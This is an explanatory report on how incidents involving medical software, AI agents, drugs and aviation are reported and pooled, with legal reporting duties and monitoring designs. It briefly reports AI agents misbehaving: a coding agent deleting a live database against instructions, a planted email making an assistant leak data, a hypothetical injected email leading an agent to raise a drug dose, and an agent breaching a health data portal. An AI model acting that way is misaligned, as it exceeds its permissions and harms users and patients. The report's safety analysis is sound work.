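HSSIB suggests that the person reporting an incident may not realise that the software matters. NHS England's patient safety team confirmed that it sees reports in which the prescribing system seems to be involved but the reporter doesn't state the problem with it. Comparing the reports with hospitals' hazard logs and helpdesk queries would help, because users complain to helpdesks about software whether or not a patient was at risk. But digital safety teams and patient safety teams may work separately, and news of faults spreads largely through user groups and professional contacts.

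Some systems list drugs alphabetically, which puts penicillin next to penicillamine, a different drug. Staff recording a penicillin allergy selected penicillamine by mistake, so the system did not warn against penicillin. Some patients had life-threatening reactions, and at least one died. This was a combined failure because it required both a confusing list and a human error. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came in 2025.

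Even a report that names the product may not be enough to locate the fault. Hospitals adapt these systems to their own needs, and tests have found that the same maker's software stops dangerous prescriptions much better in some hospitals than in others. Several makers told HSSIB that their responsibility ended once a hospital had changed the settings. The fault may therefore lie in a choice that a project team made years ago, before it disbanded, rather than in the product or the prescriber.

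Hospital inspections don't make up for missing incident reports. The Care Quality Commission told HSSIB that it concentrates on outcomes such as medication errors. Its inspectors will not necessarily look at a prescribing system unless an error report lists the system as a factor, and staff seldom write such reports.

According to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), HSSIB opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals in August, partly because the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was spotting new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

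### An American network for AI errors

ECRI, an American non-profit that has taken reports of device problems since 1972, extended its reporting network to AI in August 2026. It accepts reports of suspected errors whether or not they reached a patient. Clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

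This design suits combined failures better than a form does, because people who understand the ward and people who understand the machine look at the same event. But reporting is voluntary, and someone has to suspect the AI tool first. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they are weak evidence of how often the tools fail. The large share who were unsure is more informative, because knowing about such errors is part of these respondents' jobs.

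*ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, November 2026) reported that ECRI and the FDA would track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to decide how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

### What 487 agent records can't measure

AI agents have no equivalent of the FDA's database, so researchers must assemble records from whatever becomes public. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a working source and a supporting quotation.

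The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which the registry counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented a victim.

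| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Another field records who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, 33% of which involved real harm. A person acted on the AI system's output in 36 records, 31 of which (86%) involved real harm. This difference does not necessarily mean that people who follow AI advice are more dangerous than agents that act alone.

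The figures don't support that, because the two groups became public in different ways. Security researchers publish many harmless demonstrations of what an agent can be made to do, and these pull down the agents' percentage. At most six of the 36 records about people came from disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 285 of all 487 records. The rest mostly became public because something had gone wrong.

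Suppose that when a person acts on a bad AI output, one in 100 harmful cases becomes public, but only one in 10,000 harmless cases does. The registry's 31 harmful records would then represent 3,100 events and its five harmless records 50,000, so harm would follow in about 6% of cases instead of the 86% in the records. Calculating the risk of relying on AI would also require the number of times people relied on correct outputs, which is far larger. The registry has neither the publication rates nor this number, and Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail.

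One prolific publisher can shift the results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the 75 records from one security researcher's website, none of which involved real harm, raises the share to 31%.

The registry's figures on autonomy are misleading for a similar reason. In those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. In a separate calculation on the whole catalogue that gave each group the same mix of sources, the shares with real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents.

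The field for who acted records combined failures poorly because it allows only one value. If an agent proposes a destructive command and a tired person approves it, a curator has to decide whose action it was. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable on this question. They also gave most records several codes for the mechanism, and one of the codes is for people who trust an agent too much, so a reader could look for events in which both the person and the agent failed. Gaps in the public sources are harder to work around. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report whether any safeguard worked.

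The registry can still improve tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker's instruction sets off every one. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker have no counterpart there. (The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest.)

Older collections are broader. The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,697 by late 2026. Incident 1,697 concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners, and as far as the entry shows, the software worked as designed. Because the database includes such misuse, its total can't be compared with a count of failing agents.

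### Failures that pass every check

Companies keep better records of their own systems than the press does. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its automatic health checks. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as crashes, which took 12 minutes.

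One company's system searched a collection of documents and passed the best matches to a language model, which wrote an answer. The search converted texts into lists of numbers and compared them. A scheduled job rebuilt the collection using a newer model to produce the numbers, but the system still used the old model to convert users' questions. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. A user complained nine days after the rebuild.

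This is another case of asynchronous evolution, like the use of older guidance software on Ariane 5. Each component worked as designed, so the logs recorded no errors, and only the complaint revealed the failure.

The average detection time of 4.2 days is probably too low, because it leaves out silent failures that nobody has found. The study included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. The 51% figure may not apply widely, since the company incidents came from a small number of organisations and the open-source ones mostly from two popular toolkits.

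Paul and Nandy chose to leave out organisational failures, such as too few staff on call, although they note that these interact with technical ones. The nine-day failure is therefore classified under an outdated index. Their classification doesn't cover whether anybody was responsible for checking that the two halves of the search still matched, which may be what the company most needed to fix.

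### Too many places to report

A person who finds a fault in an AI system has to decide where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know some of the channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories, so the same fault could be recorded differently in each. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

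Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but those who receive reports do not share them by default. A hidden instruction that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models, and whoever discovers it has to tell each company separately.

In response, Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields, shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant, and can send one standard report to several developers, coordinators and databases. The shared format should make it easier to recognise later that two recipients have reports of the same event.

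The form was designed mainly around what software developers need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know a model's version, and how and where the person accessed it, as well as its name. None of the 32 organisations consulted was a hospital, and a developer has little use for knowing that a reviewer was covering two wards. For someone at the hospital to learn that, the report also has to go to the employer.

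Aviation shows that overlapping channels can together capture most incidents of a given kind. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the American aviation regulator's systems. Most of these reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated someone else's report. Those duplicates were useful because the regulator kept the information each one added. However, wildlife collisions are much easier to recognise than AI errors such as a wrong sentence in a medical note.

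Wei and Heim warn against giving one reporting system too many purposes. Some systems exist to help an industry learn and others to help an authority hold someone responsible, but people report less frankly to an agency that can fine them. Systems that tried to serve both purposes were rare in the nine American industries Wei and Heim studied. They suggest that AI may need separate systems.

### One planted email in Europe

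Legal reporting duties don't depend on goodwill, but each law covers only its own subject. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent read a ward's email and change prescriptions. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent raises a patient's dose of a blood thinner tenfold. The pharmacist who should check the change is covering two wards and approves it. The patient bleeds badly but survives.

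Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. In the EU, most of the duties this event could trigger come from other laws. The deadlines below are the ones originally adopted. There have since been proposals to change some of them, so a hospital with a real case should check the current text.

| EU law | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
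|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Serious incident involving a device | Manufacturer tells the national device authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data lost, altered or disclosed, with a risk to people | Hospital tells the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Significant incident at an essential service | Hospital tells the national cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
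| AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Model developer tells the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

Whether each reporting duty applies has little to do with the patient. The device rule covers the agent only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose, so it probably would not cover an office assistant that the hospital connected to its prescribing system. The data rule does apply, because changing a dose without authority alters personal data. The cybersecurity rule applies only if there is serious disruption or considerable damage, and lawyers could disagree about whether one injured patient is enough.

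The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but this duty will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest. Even then, device law will still cover injuries, and the AI Act will add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

If all four duties in the table applied, the device authority would learn of the wrong dose, the data authority of the altered record, and the cybersecurity team of the malicious email. The AI Office would learn that the model had followed the email's instructions, but only if the model's developer heard about the case. The pharmacist's workload triggers none of these reports. It might come out in a later investigation, or in the hospital's own incident report if somebody mentioned it.

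In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. An organisation would file once, and the system would pass the information to the authorities responsible under the GDPR, NIS2 and several related laws. The same package would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when the risk to people is high. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it binds a hospital. The proposal did not include device reports, so reports of the wrong dose and the malicious email would still go to different places.

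### The same email in California

An American hospital would face a different set of rules, and a hospital in California would have state duties as well.

| US or California law | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused | Hospital tells the manufacturer, and also the FDA if the patient died | 10 working days |
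| FDA device reporting | The same, or a malfunction that could injure | Manufacturer tells the FDA | 30 days |
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | Improper access to health data, or its use or disclosure | Hospital tells the patient and the federal health department | 60 days for the patient; for small breaches, the department can wait until after the year ends |
| California medical privacy law | Unlawful access to medical information, or its use or disclosure | Hospital tells the patient and the state health department | 15 working days |
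| California hospital law | Death or serious disability linked to a medication error, among other events | Hospital tells the state health department | 5 days, or 24 hours if the danger continues |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | "Critical safety incident" | Developer of a leading model tells the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

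The hospital law is the only one in the table triggered by a medication error, whatever its cause. It requires a death or a serious disability, so it would apply only if the bleed left lasting damage. The device route is slower and could take about six weeks. Since the patient survived, the hospital would tell the manufacturer, which would then have 30 days to tell the FDA.

The privacy laws might not apply, because they concern access, use and disclosure, and an attacker who changes a dose without seeing the record may have done none of these. In Europe, the same act is clearly a data breach.

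SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for much larger dangers. Its definitions of a critical safety incident include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. They also include injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model. The law leaves unclear whether an agent that obeys instructions in a planted email counts as a loss of control.

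In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered hospitals with 100 or more beds. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Hospitals should confirm the rule's current status before they build a procedure around the 72-hour limit.

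Most of these deadlines start when somebody discovers the event or becomes aware of it. They shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the delay before discovery, which averaged 4.2 days for the silent failures that Paul and Nandy studied.

### A breach of an Australian portal

When an AI agent causes a breach, the first organisation able to discover it may not be the one required to report it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government was not told until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

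Australia's data breach law, like Europe's, requires the organisation that holds the data to notify. That works when the holder notices the intrusion. But when the intruder is an AI agent, its developer may have a trace of every step, while the portal's owner sees some unusual requests or nothing at all. How serious the three-month gap was depends on when OpenAI understood what its agent had done. A duty on developers to warn the owners of systems their agents enter would have closed most of the gap if OpenAI knew in June, but would have changed little if it found out only in September. In that case, OpenAI would have needed to read the traces sooner.

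## Searching pooled reports for combined causes

Medicines are the clearest test of whether pooled reports can reveal a harm that needs two causes, because some pairs of drugs cause side effects that neither drug causes alone. Trials seldom detect these interactions before a drug goes on sale. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* explains that trials usually test one drug and exclude patients who take others. It cites an estimate that interactions cause about 30% of unexpected side effects.

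### Two drugs on one form

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, which name the effect and the patient's drugs. In 2008 Norén and colleagues proposed a measure called Ω (omega) for finding interactions in these reports. It compares the number of reports of an effect with both drugs against the number to expect if the drugs' separate effects simply added up. Here is an invented example:

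| Drugs named in the report | Reports | Reports of high blood sugar | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| A only | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| B only | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Both | 200 | 24 | 12% |

Drug A adds one percentage point to the background share of 1%, and drug B adds two. If the effects add together, about 4% of the 200 reports that name both drugs, or 8 reports, should mention high blood sugar. The actual number is 24.

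The exact formula, which *Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database* sets out, adds odds instead of percentages. If f is a share, the odds are o = f/(1 − f). With o₀ for neither drug, o_A for A only and o_B for B only, the expected share is

g = 1 − 1/(max(o₀, o_A) + max(o₀, o_B) − o₀ + 1)

Taking the larger value each time means that a drug with a lower share than the background counts as having no effect. Here g is 0.0396, so the expected number of reports, E, is 200 × 0.0396 = 7.9. If n is the number observed, then

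Ω = log₂((n + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)) = log₂(24.5/8.42) = 1.54

An Ω of 1 means twice as many reports as expected, so 1.54 means nearly three times as many.

The two 0.5s are there for small counts. Suppose that only five reports named both drugs and one of them mentioned high blood sugar. The expected number would be 0.2, so a single patient would make the effect look five times as common as expected. Adding 0.5 to each number shrinks that ratio to about two. Analysts also subtract a margin for chance and treat the pair as a signal only if the result is above zero:

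Ω₀₂₅ = Ω − 1.96/(ln 2 × √n)

The 24 reports give 0.96, which is a signal, and the single report gives −1.7, which is not.

Adding the effects rather than multiplying them can change the answer. If drug A doubles the share and drug B triples it, multiplying gives an expected 6%, or 12 reports. Ten reports would then be more than expected by adding but fewer than expected by multiplying. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, an analysis of two cancer drugs, found that some results depended on the method. Its main finding, an excess of pneumonia, held under both methods but was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded reports that also listed certain other cancer drugs. Adding is the better choice for combined failures, because the excess over the sum is roughly the harm that removing either cause would prevent.

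Even a cautious measure produces many false alarms when analysts search widely. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs. If 2.5% of them crossed the threshold by chance, there would be about 12,500 false alarms for each side effect.

The reports also have no true denominator, because people who take both drugs without trouble don't appear in them. The 12% in the example is a share of reports, not a patient's risk. Ω uses reports of other side effects as a substitute, which works only if nothing, such as a news story about the pair, makes people especially likely to report this effect with these two drugs.

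Ω measures extra harm when both factors are present, so it would also miss the mismatched dose units, which did no harm once both the agent and the clinic had changed.

### Paroxetine and pravastatin

In *Detecting drug interactions from adverse-event reports* (2011), Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues searched the FDA's database for pairs of drugs whose reported side effects, taken together, suggested disturbed blood sugar. They found a surprisingly strong signal for paroxetine, an antidepressant, taken with pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Both are among the most widely prescribed drugs in the world.

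The researchers then turned to hospital records, which contain blood tests whether or not anybody suspects a drug. They compared blood sugar before and during treatment in 104 patients with diabetes and 135 without. Drug Topics' *Data mining uncovers hyperglycemic drug drug interaction between paroxetine and pravastatin* gives average rises of 19 mg/dL for patients with normal blood sugar and 48 mg/dL for those with elevated levels. For comparison, about 26 mg/dL separates the top of the normal fasting range from the usual threshold for diabetes. (The paper's abstract gives 19 as the average for all patients. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 48 in the 104 patients with diabetes, since the others' blood sugar would then have fallen slightly.)

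The hospital records supplied the missing denominator, but patients who start both drugs might still differ in some other way that raises blood sugar. An experiment on mice addressed that problem. In preliminary tests, the combination raised fasting blood sugar by about 50 mg/dL. Tatonetti said a prospective trial in people was still needed.

Later evidence is consistent with the finding but does not confirm it. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* examined American reports from 2004 to 2024 and found high blood sugar in only 48 of the 4,660 in which pravastatin was the main suspect. That could mean pravastatin raises blood sugar only in combination with another drug, or not at all. A 2022 review, *Statins and Antidepressants*, still says the interaction "may" happen.

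The form prompted doctors and patients to list both drugs, so their reports of these side effects were useful even if they didn't suspect the combination. Forms for combined failures usually don't collect every factor. Someone who names the software in a report seldom mentions how tired the reviewer was.

In the invented example, analysts would still see a signal if half of the 200 reports about people on both drugs left out drug B, because Ω₀₂₅ would be about 0.6. If nine in ten left it out, only about 2 of the 20 reports naming both drugs would mention high blood sugar, and Ω₀₂₅ would fall to about −1.1. The other reports would appear under drug A alone, where they would raise the share mentioning high blood sugar from 2.0% to 2.2%, too little for anyone to notice.

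### What airlines found by joining their records

American aviation relies less on what people remember to write down, because it can link their reports to flight recordings. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, founded the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) with the industry. Members take part voluntarily, as in cybersecurity's sharing groups, and agree not to use the data to punish anyone. MITRE, a research organisation, handles the data as a trusted third party.

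The year before, a regional jet had crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after taking off from the wrong runway. Analysts later searched 5.4 million records in ten days and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Preventive Fusion*). Any one airline's own records would probably have shown no more than one. But Jay Pardee, who directed the FAA's safety analysis, acknowledged that the analysts had known what they were looking for.

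The programme's first full study did not start from an accident. Pilots had complained about frequent warnings of high ground as they approached airports near mountains. To find out why, analysts combined four kinds of record:

- flight recordings, which gave the location of each warning;
- survey maps, which gave the height of the ground;
- radar tracks, which showed the usual approach paths;
- air traffic rules, which set the lowest altitude to which controllers could direct aircraft in each area.

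The combined records showed controllers directing some aircraft into sharp turns and steep descents near ridges, which set off the warnings. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that several of the minimum altitudes were also badly designed. An airline could not have discovered that from its own data. The controllers followed their rules and the warning systems worked as designed, much like the chemical reactor's software, but the rules allowed maneuvers that set off the warnings.

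The mismatch was dangerous because the unnecessary warnings could cause alarm fatigue. A safety director at Southwest Airlines said that some crews had decided there was no hazard and continued. In response to the study, the FAA began revising the altitudes, introduced a more precise approach route at Oakland and urged airlines to update their warning software. Pardee expected these changes to remove more than 98% of the unnecessary warnings.

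Anonymity limited the early studies. MITRE received the data without the details that identified a flight, so analysts could not match a pilot's report to the recording of the same flight. In 2015 the programme demonstrated a way to match them. The FAA (2020) told Congress that the programme encrypted and removed identifying details while still merging pilots' and controllers' reports, flight recordings, radar and weather into one account of a flight. The Dutch hospital researchers, by contrast, had to discard their anonymous reports. By 2020 ASIAS had 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports, but analysts still merged them by a slow manual process.

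### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress that one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and had twelve aircraft to watch 90 seconds before the crash (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). He had asked the jet to switch to runway 33, whose approach crossed a helicopter route along the river.

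When the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, poor radio reception kept them from hearing the word "circling", which would have warned them that the jet was going to turn. They replied that they could see it and asked to keep clear of it by sight. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, although the helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet.

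The final investigation, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists what each channel had recorded about helicopters and airplanes coming close to each other near the airport:

| Channel | Period | Close approaches | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
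| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | The Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |

Several reports described problems that investigators later found, including helicopters above their altitude limit, missing traffic warnings, one controller doing two jobs, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33. But the 85 reports from pilots were among 16,116 about the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518.

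The radar data included the total number of commercial flights, 944,179, so it could be used to calculate rates. Of those flights, 1.6% came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of a helicopter. In 85 cases, or about one flight in 11,000, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. (The NTSB gives this as 0.004%, but 85 of 944,179 is 0.009%.) FlightGlobal quotes Homendy as saying in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the data "any time".

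These figures were harder to interpret before the crash. Radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other and were deliberately keeping apart, as they often were. There was also no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted, so the NTSB formed a group to sort them out.

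One of the available rates was falsely reassuring. Airliners carry a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. It issued these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. But the system doesn't issue them below 900 feet, so the rate left out the place where airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route and where the aircraft collided.

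### Why nobody acted on the warnings

Between June 2022 and May 2025, an FAA program that scanned radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 near the airport for human review. The reviewers classified none as a near collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for pilots' voluntary reports of the same event.

The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not collect flight data to monitor safety. After the accident, the FAA analysed radar data and found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

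A group of controllers at the airport's tower had already put the facts together. After a near collision in 2013, they proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". This closely matches Turner's description of a fact that is available but does not fit people's way of thinking.

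The danger was also visible without thousands of reports. The NTSB compared the helicopter route with the normal approach to runway 33 and calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane, and even closer if it flew farther out over the river. FAA rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one for Washington.

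The NTSB counted poor data sharing as a contributing factor. It put more weight, in its finding of probable cause, on where the FAA had placed the route and on the agency's failure to review the route and the available data or act on recommendations. That seems right, because better linkage would have strengthened the controllers' case, but they had already made it. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts six weeks after the crash.

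### The case against large collections

Hospitals modeled their incident reporting on aviation's, but Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that they copied the wrong part. In his account, airlines value a report mainly as the start of an investigation, whereas health services built large databases and encouraged staff to fill them. He compares these databases to the 47 filing cabinets of past investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of them of only historical interest.

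Macrae's first objection is to using counts of reports to measure safety. When reports of a problem fall, the problem may have become rarer, or staff may have grown used to it. The Army, for example, had no near-miss reports from an area where half of the helicopter flights in the radar sample had flown too high.

The volume of reports is another problem. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national collection were falls, most of which taught investigators little new. Spending ten minutes reading each report would take about 170 people a full year, when they could have been investigating instead. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises a similar argument, that volume overwhelms both local and national systems and that hospitals would do better to focus on local learning.

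Macrae is also sceptical of elaborate categories. Most reports contain little information, and asking for more discourages people from reporting and often produces wrong answers. He would keep the form short and leave the details to investigators.

Defenders of the collections accept part of this. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports from England and Wales, agrees that more reports should not be a goal in itself. The researchers would instead seek reports from particular groups of staff. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, argue that large collections are uniquely placed to raise awareness of risks, and that health services have focused on reporting incidents instead of responding to them.

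The wrong-runway events support the defenders on rare harms. An airline that thoroughly investigated its single event could not have learned that the same thing had happened more than a hundred times elsewhere. Macrae's argument is stronger for falls, which are common enough for every hospital to study its own.

His preference for short forms is harder to reconcile with searching for combined causes, because a form that records only the injury omits the second factor. Aviation partly avoids this conflict by taking altitude, speed and position from machines, so pilots need to report only what the machines cannot record.

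### What a successful search needs

The drug and aviation cases suggest four conditions for pooling reports to prevent a harm with two causes. These conditions come from a few well-known examples, so they are reasonable guesses rather than tested rules.

| Search | How records matched | Both factors recorded? | Denominator | Who had to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine and pravastatin | Same form, then same patient | Yes | Patients in hospital records | Nobody in particular |
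| Terrain warnings | Place and time | Yes | Recorded flights | The FAA, which set the altitudes |
| Washington, before the collision | Place and time | Yes, in radar data | Commercial flights | The FAA, which did not |

Shared identifiers and a record of both factors make a combination visible. A denominator then helps show whether the combination is unusual, if the measurements cover the place where the danger is. The discovery may still change nothing if no one has to respond to it. The terrain study led to new altitudes because the organisation that received the findings also controlled the cause. No organisation was in that position with the paroxetine finding, which may be why reviewers were still describing it as a possibility eleven years later.

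The Washington collision shows that requiring reviews is not enough, because the FAA was already supposed to review its helicopter routes. The NTSB has recommended an independent audit of how the FAA manages safety and shares data at its air traffic facilities. It also wants the FAA to define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters, and tell everyone involved in a near collision while the relevant data still exist.

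## Monitoring deployed AI agents across channels

Aviation had to add shared identifiers to its existing records, but a hospital about to install an AI agent can plan them in advance. For example, an agent might read patients' records and draft changes to their medicines, with a pharmacist approving, editing or rejecting each change. Some parts of a monitoring system for such an agent are already in use elsewhere, while others have only been proposed.

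### What is already in use

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets up several reporting channels. Doctronic must log every decision point, tell pharmacists which renewals came from the agent, and let pharmacists and patients pass a case to a physician. It must also tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of. Physicians check every renewal at first and later review 5–10% of them each month.

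About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. At that point, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic says its agent agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Even if someone had followed up 600 patients and found no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 600 patients.

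The agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how carefully the physicians checked, since a physician who approved everything would agree with the agent 100% of the time. The contract's monthly figures and benchmarks don't include the time physicians spent on each review or the number of cases waiting. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results for the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review. In October the state signed further agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others, which will test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

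Canvas Medical, an American software company, has connected more of its channels. Its agent, Hyperscribe, listens to consultations and drafts entries for the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company labels its logs by processing stage and links clinicians' feedback to a record of the investigation that followed. One clinician complained that the software had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. Engineers traced the error to vague instructions at one stage and rewrote them. Feedback also revealed that clinicians could not stop a recording while it was paused, a problem that tests of the finished notes could not have detected.

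Over three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. That is encouraging, but there were only 107 pieces of feedback, and clinicians who keep meeting errors may stop reporting them. Several of the researchers work for Canvas. The company tracks test scores, feedback, technical performance and cost, but this list omits patient outcomes and clinicians' workload.

Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026) that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers companies are deploying. The rest of the medication agent's design, including its rules for combined failures, is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.

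### One overdose in seven channels

Suppose a man in hospital takes digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. His kidneys have been getting worse since March. The agent requests his latest kidney test, but the request times out and the software returns a stored result from March. The agent drafts a higher dose. The pharmacist, who is covering two wards, approves it after six seconds.

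| Channel | Who holds it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Supplier | The agent read a normal kidney test and proposed a higher dose |
| Tool log | Supplier and hospital | One request timed out, and a stored result replaced it |
| Approval record | Hospital | Approval after six seconds, no edits |
| Alert load and staffing | Hospital | 140 alerts that shift, one pharmacist for two wards |
| Complaints | Hospital | His daughter says he feels sick |
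| Patient outcomes | Hospital laboratory | Too much digoxin in the blood five days later |
| Security alerts | Hospital and supplier | None |

Every entry has an innocent explanation. Requests time out daily, six seconds is enough for a simple change, and many hospital patients feel sick. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a similar example from maintenance work. An AI assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component seems to have failed.

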